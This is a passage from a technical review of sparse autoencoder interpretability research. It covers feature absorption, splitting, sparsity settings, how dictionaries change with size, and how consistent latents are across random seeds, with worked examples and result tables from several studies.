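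Anders and colleagues also tried data in which three quarters of the inputs contained a single feature. By the same calculation, the sparsity penalty now averaged 0.63 for the true features and 0.77 for the pairs. More SAEs found the true features, but some still learned pairs, which suggests that training got stuck. Demian Till, who had earlier predicted that SAEs would learn combinations, suspected the same of the equal-strength runs.

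Till had proposed penalizing the cosine similarity between decoder directions. This didn't help in this model because the pairs are spaced around the circle exactly as the true features are. A version using absolute similarities made some latents collapse onto each other.

These results may not hold for larger sets of features. With two features in each set, there are four features and four pairs, so a dictionary of pairs needs no more latents than a dictionary of single features. With $n$ features in each set, there are $n^2$ pairs but only $2n$ features, and Anders and colleagues expect SAEs to recover the true features when $n$ is large.

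### Absorption

When one feature implies another, as being the word "lion" implies starting with L, a general latent can stop firing on some of the cases it appears to cover. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named this effect absorption and proved that an L1 penalty rewards it.

Let $f_L$ and $f_{lion}$ be perpendicular directions of length 1 for "starts with L" and "lion", each with strength 1 when present. The proof follows a family of SAEs indexed by a number $\delta$ from 0 to 1:

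| Latent | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| "starts with L" | $f_L - \delta f_{lion}$ | $f_L$ |
| "lion" | $f_{lion}$ | $f_{lion} + \delta f_L$ |

On another L word, such as "lamp", the general latent has the value 1 and the lion latent is off, so the reconstruction is $f_L$, as it should be. On "lion", the general latent has the value $1 - \delta$ and the lion latent has the value 1. The reconstruction is

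$$(1-\delta) f_L + (f_{lion} + \delta f_L) = f_L + f_{lion},$$

which is correct for every $\delta$. If $p$ is the share of inputs with "lion" and $q$ the share with other L words, the average L1 cost is

$$p(2-\delta) + q.$$

This falls steadily as $\delta$ rises. At $\delta = 1$ the general latent is completely off on "lion", and the lion latent supplies the letter.

In the proof, the lion latent's decoder direction can grow longer than 1, which many SAEs don't allow. Rescaling the direction to length 1 raises the latent's activation to $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, so the sparsity penalty on "lion" becomes $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. The penalty still falls from 2 to 1.41 as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1, the same reduction as for the blue square.

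Chanin and colleagues then trained an SAE with four latents on four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one occurred only alongside another, the SAE learned the absorbed solution for that pair and still recovered the other two features. The SAE had as many latents as features, so a shortage of latents did not cause the absorption.

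Absorption can also be partial. When the general feature's strength varied, its latent stayed weakly active to correct the reconstruction. Its value was 0.22 when both features were at strength 1, and zero when the general feature fell to 0.75. In another run, where the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent fired at 0.67 when both features were present and at 1 when the general feature was alone.

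Ordinary splitting is less harmful than absorption. In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens starting with lowercase "l" and another for uppercase "L". A researcher can recover "starts with L" by checking both. After absorption, the researcher would also have to find the "lion" latent and every other word latent that encodes the first letter in place of the "starts with L" latent. So an inactive "starts with L" latent doesn't mean the model has failed to represent the first letter.

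### When a general latent replaces specific ones

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for nearly the opposite outcome, in which one general latent replaces several specific ones. In their model, each fruit's direction is a shared fruit direction of length 1 plus a perpendicular part of length $\alpha$ specific to that fruit.

Suppose $k$ fruits are present together and each active latent costs $\lambda$. Separate latents reconstruct the activation exactly at a cost of $\lambda k$. A single fruit latent costs only $\lambda$ but misses the particular parts, for an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The single latent is at least as cheap when

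$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.5 for two fruits and 0.33 for four. With one fruit, the general latent is never the better choice, because it doesn't reduce the penalty. The penalty can therefore erase the difference between apples and pears in a shopping list but preserve it in a text about apples alone.

Zhang and colleagues checked the formula against simulated data in 30 settings, but the check compared the same two losses as the formula, so it provides little evidence about training. They also trained TopK SAEs, whose behaviour changed within one step of the predicted sparsity in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, the dictionaries kept a general latent alongside latents for the particular parts, a mixture the formula doesn't include.

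### Molecules

Peng and colleagues call a latent that mixes several atomic directions a molecule. They use this idea to explain how a general latent can disappear and then return as a dictionary grows. Their example has three atoms, which are pet, dog and cat. Suppose the three directions are perpendicular, all strengths are 1, and every pet text is about either a dog or a cat, with both equally common.

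With only one latent, the best direction is mostly pet, plus some dog and some cat. The latent reconstructs a dog text as one unit of pet, half a unit of dog and half a unit of cat, with a squared error of 0.5. It fires on every pet text, so a researcher would reasonably label it "pet".

With two latents, one can now combine the pet and dog directions and the other the pet and cat directions, so a single active latent reconstructs each text exactly. No latent fires on all pet texts any more, although both latents still include the pet direction.

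**Three latents.** A third latent helps only because the strengths vary. Suppose a text has a pet strength of 1 and a dog strength of 0.5. The pet-and-dog molecule reconstructs it with an error of 0.125, while separate latents for pet and dog reconstruct it exactly. With one latent for each of the three atoms, the autoencoder reconstructs every text in the family exactly, and it again has a separate latent for pet.

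But this works only if two latents can be active on the same text. If only one can be active, the pet latent would leave an error of 0.25 on that text, twice what the molecule leaves. The SAE would do better to keep the molecules and use the third latent for something else. Either too few latents or too tight a sparsity limit can therefore cause splitting.

The return of the pet latent seems to conflict with Chanin and colleagues' four-latent experiment, where absorption persisted in a dictionary of the right size, but the two results rest on different assumptions. An L1 penalty still favours pairing "pet" with a pet-and-dog molecule, by the same 1.21 to 1.5 as in the blue-square case, but a limit of two active latents does not. Peng and colleagues also let a child be stronger than its parent, which rules out the molecule, whereas Chanin and colleagues' proof fixes both strengths at 1.

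Peng and colleagues found a similar pattern in SAEs trained on gemini-embedding-2, a Google model that turns texts into vectors. For the latent closest to "starts with a", they measured the share of inputs on which it fired for several two-letter prefixes:

| Dictionary size | ah | ab | ap | as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

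The SAE with 2,048 latents had separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as", whose directions all contained some of the "a" direction. Peng and colleagues measured these mixtures using the largest SAE's latents as stand-ins for atoms, so the measurement can't show that those latents are atomic.

The smaller SAEs in this comparison also had fewer active latents. When Peng and colleagues gave them as many active latents as the largest SAE, the dip disappeared. The sparsity limit seems to have been the main cause of the dip, at least in this case.

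### The wrong sparsity setting

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, and that setting it lower produces wrong features even when the data contain true ones. Researchers often treat L0 instead as a free choice between simpler descriptions and more accurate ones.

They prove this for two features and an SAE that can activate only one latent at a time. In their numerical example, one feature (say, French) occurs alone on 40% of inputs and together with the other (say, legal text) on another 40%. If the latents point in the correct directions, the SAE misses one feature whenever both occur, for an average error of 0.4. Tilting the French latent towards legal text reduces the error to as little as 0.15.

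Turning the legal latent into a French-legal latent and leaving the French latent as it is reduces the error further, to zero. The French latent is then off on every French legal text, so this is another case of absorption, this time without any L1 penalty.

Setting an SAE's L0 too low can also mix features that are correlated, even if neither implies the other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a dataset with five features, two of them active on average, where the first feature was moderately correlated with the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. They started another SAE at this correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8, and training moved it away from that solution. The latents for the other four features each picked up a component of the first feature, which was negative when the correlation was negative. They suggest that a latent for French poetry could similarly contain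 a meaningless negative component of Harry Potter.

In a larger dataset with 50 features, 11 were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the features, but with an L0 of 5 every latent was a mixture of features. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the correct directions had 4.88. Researchers usually compare SAEs on accuracy at equal sparsity, so they would choose the one with mixed latents.

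Setting L0 too high, at 18, also produced mixtures, though many latents were still correct. An L0 that starts too high is easier to correct than one that starts too low. An SAE whose L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 during training learned the correct features, while one whose L0 was raised from 2 to 11 still had many wrong latents.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating the correct L0 for language models from the average absolute cosine similarity between decoder directions, since latents that mix the same features should resemble one another. In the 50-feature data, this average was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Performance on more than 100 classification tasks also peaked near that L0. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100, so they may be too sparse.

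The estimate is rough. For one layer of Gemma, the curve was nearly flat over a wide range, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the estimate mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low. There might not be a single correct value, since at an L0 of 750 on another layer, some latents seemed to fire too often and others not often enough.

### From constructed data to language models

Experiments on constructed data show that an L1 penalty is enough to cause absorption when one feature implies another, even if the features are perpendicular and there are enough latents for all of them. These experiments can't establish that the same mechanism operates in a particular language model, where the true features, their strengths and their correlations are unknown.

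The results also depend on how researchers build the data. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the data had 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. Although all the SAEs had the matching size and L0, three types recovered almost none of the true features while explaining 67% to 73% of the variance. A fourth type, TopK, recovered nearly all of them in one version of the data. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a larger benchmark that includes correlated and hierarchical features, found that stronger correlations raised the variance explained but made the latents slightly worse at detecting the true features, which fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's account of mixing.

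Suppose an SAE trained on a real model has a "starts with L" latent that does not activate on "lion". The cause could be absorption, or the model might not represent the word's first letter at that layer. If it is absorption, the direction of the latent for "lion" should include some of the letter direction, and removing that part should make the model worse at naming the first letter. Chanin and colleagues ran this kind of test on Gemma 2 2B and found absorption in every SAE they examined.

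## What changes when the dictionary gets larger

The true features of a real language model are unknown, but researchers can train dictionaries of several sizes on the same activations and see which latents stay, which split and which are new in the larger dictionaries.

### Early reports

Bricken and colleagues did this for their one-layer model. Their dictionary of 512 latents had one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as strings of letters and digits. The dictionary of 4,096 had three, and the dictionary of 16,384 had many more. Of the three, one fired mainly on letters within base64 strings and another mainly on digits. The last was harder to explain until the researchers decoded the strings on which it fired and found ordinary text. (One of them, ICAgICAg, is six spaces.)

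Distinguishing letters from digits helps predict the next token. The tokenizer joins neighbouring digits into one token, so the token after a group of digits never starts with another digit. Some latents merged as the dictionary grew, so the splits didn't form a neat tree.

In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained three much larger dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. A San Francisco latent in the smallest dictionary split into two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The two larger dictionaries also had latents for earthquakes, but the researchers found nothing related among the nearest latents in the smallest.

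Chemical elements showed a similar pattern. Elements that the training text mentions frequently almost always had their own latent, while rarely mentioned ones did not. Larger dictionaries included rarer concepts. As a rough rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working latents. Even the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude could list them all. A concept without its own latent might still be present in the reconstruction. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

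A larger dictionary can describe the same content more finely or add content that the smaller one missed. Finer description would be a fairly mild problem for an inventory, since the smaller dictionary would still cover everything in broad terms. If much of the content is new, the smaller dictionary was incomplete.

### Moving latents between dictionaries

To separate the two effects, Leask and colleagues added latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, a method they call stitching. They used eight dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768.

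A latent moved into the smaller SAE keeps its encoder and decoder weights, and its contribution is added to that SAE's reconstruction. Suppose the activation for a French contract is (1, 1), and the smaller SAE has a French latent but no legal one, so it reconstructs (1, 0). Adding a legal latent that contributes (0, 1) removes the error. Adding a second French latent instead gives (2, 0), which raises the squared error from 1 to 2. A latent that lowers the error probably carries information the smaller SAE lacked, and one that raises it probably repeats information already there.

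There are too many combinations of latents to test, so Leask and colleagues sort them using their similarity threshold, 0.7 for GPT-2. A latent is "novel" if nothing in the smaller dictionary reaches the threshold, and otherwise it is a "reconstruction" latent. An earlier write-up by Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, gives the results of adding each latent from the 1,536-latent dictionary to the 768-latent one:

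| Type of latent | Lowered the error | Raised the error |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction | 281 | 598 |

By this measure, 43% of the larger dictionary was new. The threshold works well for novel latents, but about a third of the latents it classed as repeats also lowered the error, so it does not separate the two groups cleanly. Bussmann and Leask call their choice of 0.7 somewhat arbitrary. Leask and colleagues also compared dictionaries of the same size and found that 94% of latents had a counterpart above the threshold, so chance differences between training runs probably account for few of the novel latents.

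One of the novel latents fires on the phrase "make sure". The closest latent in the smaller dictionary fires on words like "suggest" and "note", and its similarity is only 0.35. The smaller SAE has no latent for "make sure", and its mean squared error rises from 2.70 to 3.29 when the larger SAE's "make sure" latent is active. The larger SAE's error rises about half as much, from 2.23 to 2.52. The other novel latents showed a similar pattern on average.

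Adding all 657 novel latents reduced the smaller SAE's error by almost 10%, while the full 1,536-latent SAE has an error 18% lower. The stitched SAE also had 53 active latents per token instead of 35, which usually reduces error anyway. The "make sure" comparison is better evidence of a gap, because the extra error occurs on the inputs where the missing latent would fire.

Reconstruction latents can replace their counterparts in the smaller dictionary. Leask and colleagues linked every pair of latents whose similarity was above the threshold and swapped each linked group as a whole. Most swaps slightly increased the error, but nearly all reduced the number of active latents. By adding novel latents and then swapping the rest, they could move gradually from 768 latents to 12,288. They obtained similar results for Gemma.

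Some swaps were ordinary splits. For example, the 768-latent dictionary has a single weekday latent whose direction is close to the average of the separate latents for Monday, Tuesday and so on in the 49,152-latent dictionary. In other groups, one latent from the larger dictionary resembled several from the smaller one. This is explained by composition rather than splitting, as when latents for blue and square merge into one latent for blue squares.

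The largest GPT-2 dictionary has 128 times as many latents as the smallest, but its error is still 42% of the smallest one's. Bussmann and Leask built mixed dictionaries by collecting novel latents from dictionaries of several sizes. One with about 40,000 latents had a lower error than the ordinary dictionary of 98,304. However, the mixed dictionaries also had far more active latents. One with 10,485 latents used 110 per token, while an ordinary dictionary of 12,288 used 44. The researchers were unsure whether the mixed dictionaries were an improvement, because no good measure of a dictionary's quality exists.

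### Taking latents apart

If larger dictionaries contain merged features, it should be possible to separate them. Leask and colleagues tried this with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. They trained it on the 49,152 directions of one GPT-2 dictionary. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction. It explained 55.47% of the variance in the directions.

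The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to label the meta-latents. To test the labels, they gave the model those of the meta-latents active on one SAE latent and had it pick that latent's description from five options. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for random guessing, so the decompositions contain a good deal of information about what the latents mean.

The main example comes from Bart, Michael and Patrick, in *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, who broke down a latent for Albert Einstein. For comparison, they looked up the most similar latents in a dictionary of 3,072:

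| Meta-latent | Strength | Counterpart in the 3,072 dictionary | Similarity to the Einstein latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and scientists | 0.31 | Science and scientists | 0.39 |
| Prominent figures | 0.30 | Prominent figures | 0.37 |
| Cosmic and astronomical terms | 0.25 | Astronomical terms | 0.30 |
| German names, places and words | 0.21 | Germany or Germans | 0.31 |
| Electricity and energy | 0.20 | None among the closest six | |
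| Words starting with a capital E | 0.19 | None among the closest six | |

Of the six closest latents in the smaller dictionary, the other two were one for economics, mathematics or physics and, less plausibly, one for organisations such as Wikileaks and Airbnb. The meta-SAE had no part for relativity and used one for electricity instead, presumably because electricity is a more common topic.

Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest direction from a small, ordinary SAE and retrained the encoder. The reconstruction became only slightly worse, so many latents in the large dictionary can be approximated by adding up latents from a small one.

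A second meta-SAE, trained on all eight GPT-2 dictionaries together, showed a similar pattern of splitting. The dictionary with 24,576 latents had one for the word "talk", which the meta-SAE represented with a single meta-latent for talking and speaking. In the dictionary with 49,152 latents, this latent had split into seven. Several of these combined the talking meta-latent with another, such as one for verbs used as nouns or one for phrases like "let's". Bart and colleagues suspect that their choice of data contributed to this tidy result. A direction that recurs in several dictionaries appears several times in the training set, so the meta-SAE is likely to learn a meta-latent for it.

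### Whether the model builds Einstein from parts

Leask and colleagues conclude that many latents in large dictionaries are not atomic. It is less clear whether the model itself combines "German", "scientist" and the other parts when it processes "Einstein", or whether those parts exist only in the meta-SAE's description.

The decomposition reflects some real structure, because random directions in 768 dimensions would be much harder to compress into four parts each. Composition would explain this structure if the model activates separate features for Germany and science whenever it reads about Einstein.

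However, the same structure could arise without composition. If a model has a separate feature for every French city, these features might have similar directions because the model should make similar predictions after each of them. A meta-SAE would then probably find a "French city" part, even if the model never computes such a feature separately. Bricken and colleagues had proposed this kind of explanation for clusters of similar latents.

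A reader of the post by Bart and colleagues made the related objection that even an ideal SAE might allow a smaller, less accurate meta-SAE, if some properties are rare enough to leave out with little added error. Another reader replied that the latents of an ideal SAE would have no structure relating them, so a meta-SAE would have nothing to find. This reply seems too strong to me as a general rule, because a model could use separate features that are still similar to each other.

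The parts a meta-SAE finds also depend on its size. Bart and colleagues point out that a meta-SAE with as many latents as the original dictionary would learn the same latents again, so the Einstein latent would have only one part. They claim only that the parts they found are plausibly "more atomic" than the original latents, not that they are the true parts. The decomposition is also incomplete. If the six meta-latents in the table were perpendicular, they would account for only about 37% of the Einstein direction's squared length. The rest could be something specific to Einstein or parts that the meta-SAE missed.

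Bart and colleagues also draw on two philosophical accounts of concepts. On the containment model, a complex concept has other concepts as parts, so the concept of Einstein would contain the concept of German. On the inferential model, two concepts are connected because someone who thinks of one is disposed to infer the other. The Einstein latent might then be linked to Germany without containing it, and neither would be more basic.

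Interventions can show whether later layers respond to part of a latent on its own. Bart and colleagues ran a small experiment on GPT-2 using facts about cities. When they replaced the Tokyo latent with the Paris latent, all four facts they tested changed, and the model favoured France, French, Europe and the euro. When they instead removed three of Tokyo's meta-latents and added one for features of Romance languages, the language changed to French and the currency to the euro, but the country and continent remained Japan and Asia.

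This is weak evidence that the model can use the parts separately. The researchers searched every combination of meta-latents for the two cities, and some successful edits only narrowly changed the preferred answer. One edit moved Tokyo to France by adding a meta-latent for the letters "-us", a result they could not explain satisfactorily.

### Latents that persist

Peng and colleagues found much more stability, as their atomic theory predicts. They tested the prediction on two models that turn texts into vectors, gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. For each model, they trained TopK SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on about 90 million texts.

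They call a latent persistent if it has a match in every larger dictionary. For each pair of dictionaries, they found the largest possible set of one-to-one matches with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between the latents' directions. At size 4,096, 72.6% of the Gemini latents and 69.4% of the Nemotron latents had a match in all five larger dictionaries. When they matched latents by the correlation between their activation values instead, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%.

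Persistence was lower at some other sizes. The table also shows what happened when Peng and colleagues retrained the smaller dictionary with 128 active latents and compared it with the same larger ones:

| Dictionary size | Gemini | Gemini, 128 active | Nemotron | Nemotron, 128 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 43.2% | 50.6% | 41.0% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 58.7% | 69.4% | 63.6% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 39.3% | 38.9% | 41.5% |

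Fewer than half of the latents at size 32,768 were persistent, even though they needed matches in only two larger dictionaries. This fits the theory, since the latents added in a larger dictionary should represent rarer features, which are harder to recover. In the dictionaries of 16,384 to 65,536 latents, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one about 80% to 92% of the time. The association was weaker in the smallest dictionaries.

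The larger dictionaries also had about as many broad latents as the smaller ones, and more narrow ones. Peng and colleagues contrast this with k-means clustering, where the average group must shrink as the number of groups grows. They acknowledge that part of the difference arises because k-means assigns each text to exactly one group, while an SAE can activate both a broad latent and a narrow one on the same text.

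Peng and colleagues also trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on five mixtures of text. One mixture contained all the datasets, one contained only those built from Wikipedia, one contained the rest, and two divided the datasets at random. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched between dictionaries trained on different mixtures, depending on the pair. Some pairs shared training data because the full mixture included the others, but the Wikipedia and non-Wikipedia mixtures had no datasets in common.

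The baseline was principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. At most 15% of these directions matched, and the median was 1%, so similar data don't automatically produce similar directions. But PCA is a fairly easy baseline to beat, because when several components explain nearly the same amount of variance, a small change in the data can rotate them into quite different directions.

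### Why the results differ

Part of the conflict comes from which latents each group counted. Leask and colleagues counted how many latents in the larger dictionary were new, while Peng and colleagues counted how many from the smaller dictionary remained. A larger dictionary can keep all the latents of a smaller one and still add many more. For example, the 2,974 persistent Gemini directions at size 4,096 would make up only 2.3% of the dictionary of 131,072.

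The number of latents that count as persistent also depends on the matching rule. Suppose a latent for dogs splits into three latents for different breeds, each with a similarity of 0.75 to the original. One of the three can serve as its match, so the dog latent counts as persistent even though no single latent now fires on all dogs. Matching by activation is stricter in this case. If the latents are rare and fire at a constant strength, one that covers a third of the dog texts has a correlation of only about 0.58 with the original, and it would have to cover about half to reach 0.7. The activation results are therefore better evidence that many latents kept their meaning, and around 60% or more still have a match by activation at size 4,096.

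Peng and colleagues also tried a rule that counts a pair only if neither latent has any other match above the threshold. For the different training mixtures, this barely changed the range, from 26–59% to 25–57%, so competing matches seem to be uncommon there.

The studies also differ in sparsity. Leask and colleagues used the same L1 penalty for all their GPT-2 dictionaries, which had between 35 and 44 active latents at every size. Peng and colleagues raised the number of active latents from 32 to 128 and used no L1 penalty. Both choices should reduce the pressure to merge features. Peng and colleagues think that the San Francisco latents in Anthropic's dictionaries resemble each other because each includes a shared direction for the region, and that a weaker sparsity penalty would let the SAE learn that direction separately.

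They found some support for this in their own dictionaries. The median cosine similarity between pairs of Gemini latents for prefixes beginning with "a" fell from 0.144 at size 32,768 to 0.008 at size 131,072. The number of active latents also doubled between these sizes, so we can't attribute the change to dictionary size alone.

Using 128 active latents lowered the Gemini figure at size 4,096 by 14 percentage points, but the intermediate dictionaries in that comparison still had 64 active latents. The drop might come from this mismatch rather than from the use of 128, so the test doesn't fully settle how much sparsity matters for persistence. More than half of the latents remained persistent, however, so the increasing sparsity allowance doesn't explain the whole result.

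The most important difference may be the models. An embedding model produces one vector for a whole text, and its training brings related texts close together. Each of GPT-2's vectors belongs to a single token and helps predict the next one. A direction for "potatoes" might be equally useful in both, but GPT-2 also has to represent things like whether "talk" is a noun or a verb. Peng and colleagues suggest residual streams as a natural next test.

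The finding that small dictionaries are incomplete still holds, and the atomic theory predicts it too. The composed latents in GPT-2 are also real, at least as properties of those SAEs. But the stronger conclusion of Leask and colleagues, that making SAEs larger is unlikely to produce canonical units, now looks doubtful. Their experiments didn't vary sparsity along with size, so they can't rule out that a larger dictionary with more active latents would do better.

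Persistence doesn't show that a latent is atomic. One Gemini latent at size 4,096 fires on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers film franchise. A mixture like this could persist if it were also useful in larger SAEs, although the largest Gemini dictionary has separate latents for these meanings. Since common latents persist most often, the result provides the least evidence about the rare features an auditor might be looking for.

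### Dominant latents and the right number of concepts

A latent that persists can still be hard to interpret. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) examined more than 600 SAEs, mostly trained on small language models, and compared latents by dominance, which is a latent's average share of the total activation on an input. A few latents accounted for a disproportionate share of the activity. In the median SAE, the ten that fired most often, out of thousands, made up 7.8% of it.

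A language model tested each label by using only that label to order three passages on which the latent had low, medium and high activation. Random guessing would succeed one time in six. For the most dominant quarter of latents, the model succeeded 61.8% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The difference is small on average, and 65.2% of the SAEs showed it. It was larger in some types, such as BatchTopK, where the most dominant quarter scored 61.5% and the least dominant 69.9%. Two types, Gated and JumpReLU, showed no significant deficit, possibly because the ones tested had many active latents.

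Dominant latents were also more often redundant. Zhang and Wang counted pairs of latents in the same dictionary whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median SAE, latents in the most dominant quarter belonged to 1.64 times as many of these pairs as the average active latent.

In Pythia-160M, for example, one latent fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose" and "'s". They rarely fire together, but their decoder directions have a similarity of 0.74. Adding either direction to the model's activations made the word "aim" more likely by a similar amount. The researchers use the term feature sharding for cases where an SAE divides one direction among several latents that fire in different contexts.

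These two latents have similar effects on the model's predictions, but a grammarian would say they detect different things. They might therefore be duplicates in a list of effects but not in a list of what the text contains.

Zhang and Wang's framework makes this dependence explicit. They argue that latents and concepts should ideally correspond one to one. They derive five criteria for a good dictionary: it should have no redundant latents, cover every concept, give each latent a single meaning, contain no latents that never fire, and use few latents per input. The first four follow from the one-to-one ideal, while the last keeps explanations short enough for people to read.

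A one-to-one list also requires the right number of latents. If there are 10,000 concepts to represent, a dictionary of 5,000 latents must either omit some concepts or assign several to the same latent. With 20,000 latents, some must go unused or share a concept with others. On this view, we would expect some feature splitting when a dictionary is too large.

But the number of concepts depends on how finely one divides them. The seven latents for "talk" are redundant in a list with one entry per word, but useful in a list that distinguishes grammatical roles. Zhang and Wang define the one-to-one requirement relative to a set of concepts at a stated level of detail. They add that one could infer such a set from a real model only if the dictionary's size were already close to the true number of concepts, which is hard to verify.

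Peng and colleagues theorize that a model's activations are sparse sums of atoms. If they are right, the number of atoms is a fact about the model and doesn't depend on how people divide up concepts. Nobody knows that number, but Peng and colleagues expect it to be very large.

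## What changes when only the random seed differs

Dictionaries of different sizes are bound to differ somewhat, so a stricter test of uniqueness is to change only the random seed. If the data determined a single dictionary and training reliably found it, every run would end with the same latents in a different order.

### From two runs to nine

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs, differing only in random seed, on the output of one of Pythia-160M's feedforward blocks, which process each token separately. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and was trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Under their strict rule, which requires the encoder and decoder weights to agree on a latent's partner, only 42% of latents had a counterpart in the other SAE. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%.

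They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia with new seeds. About 35% of the latents in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight ($0.58^8 \approx 0.013$). Some latents must therefore reappear in nearly every run and others in almost none. The share of latents unique to one run fell slowly as they added runs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the data best. If that trend continues, every new run will add latents that no earlier run had.

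Many of the unshared latents had labels that scored well, so they are not all noise, although shared latents had better labels on average. Paulo and Belrose illustrate this with a hand-picked latent that fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.87 out of 1. The latent paired with it in the second SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and fired on short groups of characters inside longer words. The second SAE might still represent the country names through a combination of other latents, which a comparison of single directions cannot detect.

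Absorption doesn't seem to be the main reason the runs disagree. It becomes more common when fewer latents are active and when training lasts longer, but both of those changes made the runs agree more. Paulo and Belrose instead attribute the disagreement to the loss, which has many local minima. Training can settle in different ones depending on where it starts.

### Why other studies found more agreement

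Earlier work on GPT-2 suggested that SAEs were fairly stable. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) found that ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty learned similar features from different seeds. Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of the same size and found a counterpart for 94% of latents.

Paulo and Belrose point out that these studies used smaller dictionaries and a different type of SAE. Size explains little of Braun and colleagues' result, because they started with 46,080 latents and about 26,000 were still active after training. The type of SAE is a better explanation, because when Paulo and Belrose compared several types on GPT-2, those with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs did.

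The training objective also affects how much features vary between seeds. When Braun and colleagues trained SAEs to preserve the model's predictions without having to reconstruct its activations, different seeds produced quite different features. When they also required the SAEs to reproduce the activations of later layers, the features were again similar across seeds. Evidently, many sets of features can lead to the same predictions, so testing predictions alone would not single out one of them.

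Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reported high agreement even for TopK SAEs. They trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M, paired the latents one to one, and found an average similarity of 0.80 between paired decoder directions. This average doesn't measure the share of latents that match. If half the pairs had a similarity of 1 and half had 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half would pass a threshold of 0.7. In their data, 83% of pairs had a similarity above 0.58, so at most 83% could have passed the 0.7 threshold.

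Their figure is also close to the best case, since they tried several settings for each type of SAE and kept the one with the highest agreement. But Nelson and colleagues measured 0.81 for TopK SAEs with 4,096 latents on another layer of the same model, so the result does not depend entirely on the choice of settings. Paulo and Belrose's stricter matching rule and larger dictionaries probably account for much of the remaining gap.

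Song and colleagues, however, found TopK SAEs more consistent than L1 ones. According to *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026), Paulo and Belrose have suggested that dead latents, which never fire, partly explain this remaining conflict. A dead latent gets little training signal, so its direction is unlikely to match anything in another run. In *Aligned Training* (2026), Brzozowski and Chung found that about 20% of latents were dead in ordinary ReLU SAEs of 4,096 latents. Even if the other 80% matched perfectly, the average similarity would be only a little above 0.8. Some researchers leave dead latents out. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), for example, counts a latent as alive only if its encoder and decoder weights have a similarity above 0.1. Such a choice could reverse which of two SAE types ranks as more consistent.

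The studies agree better about which latents reappear. Song and colleagues grouped latents by how often they fire:

| Firings per million tokens | Latents | Average similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

Paulo and Belrose likewise found that the latents that fired most often appeared in all nine runs, although a fair number of unshared latents also fired often.

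Two runs can disagree even when both have found every true feature. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on a constructed dataset with 80 features. The best 80 latents had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true features, but the two full dictionaries had a similarity of only 0.77 to each other. Only the second comparison includes the surplus latents. Some of the disagreement between real SAEs could be equally harmless, but only if they had more latents than the model has features, which seems unlikely.

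### Ninety-six runs

A few runs can show whether a latent reappeared, but they are too few to estimate how likely it was to reappear. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active at a time. For every latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to that latent's own. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of runs.

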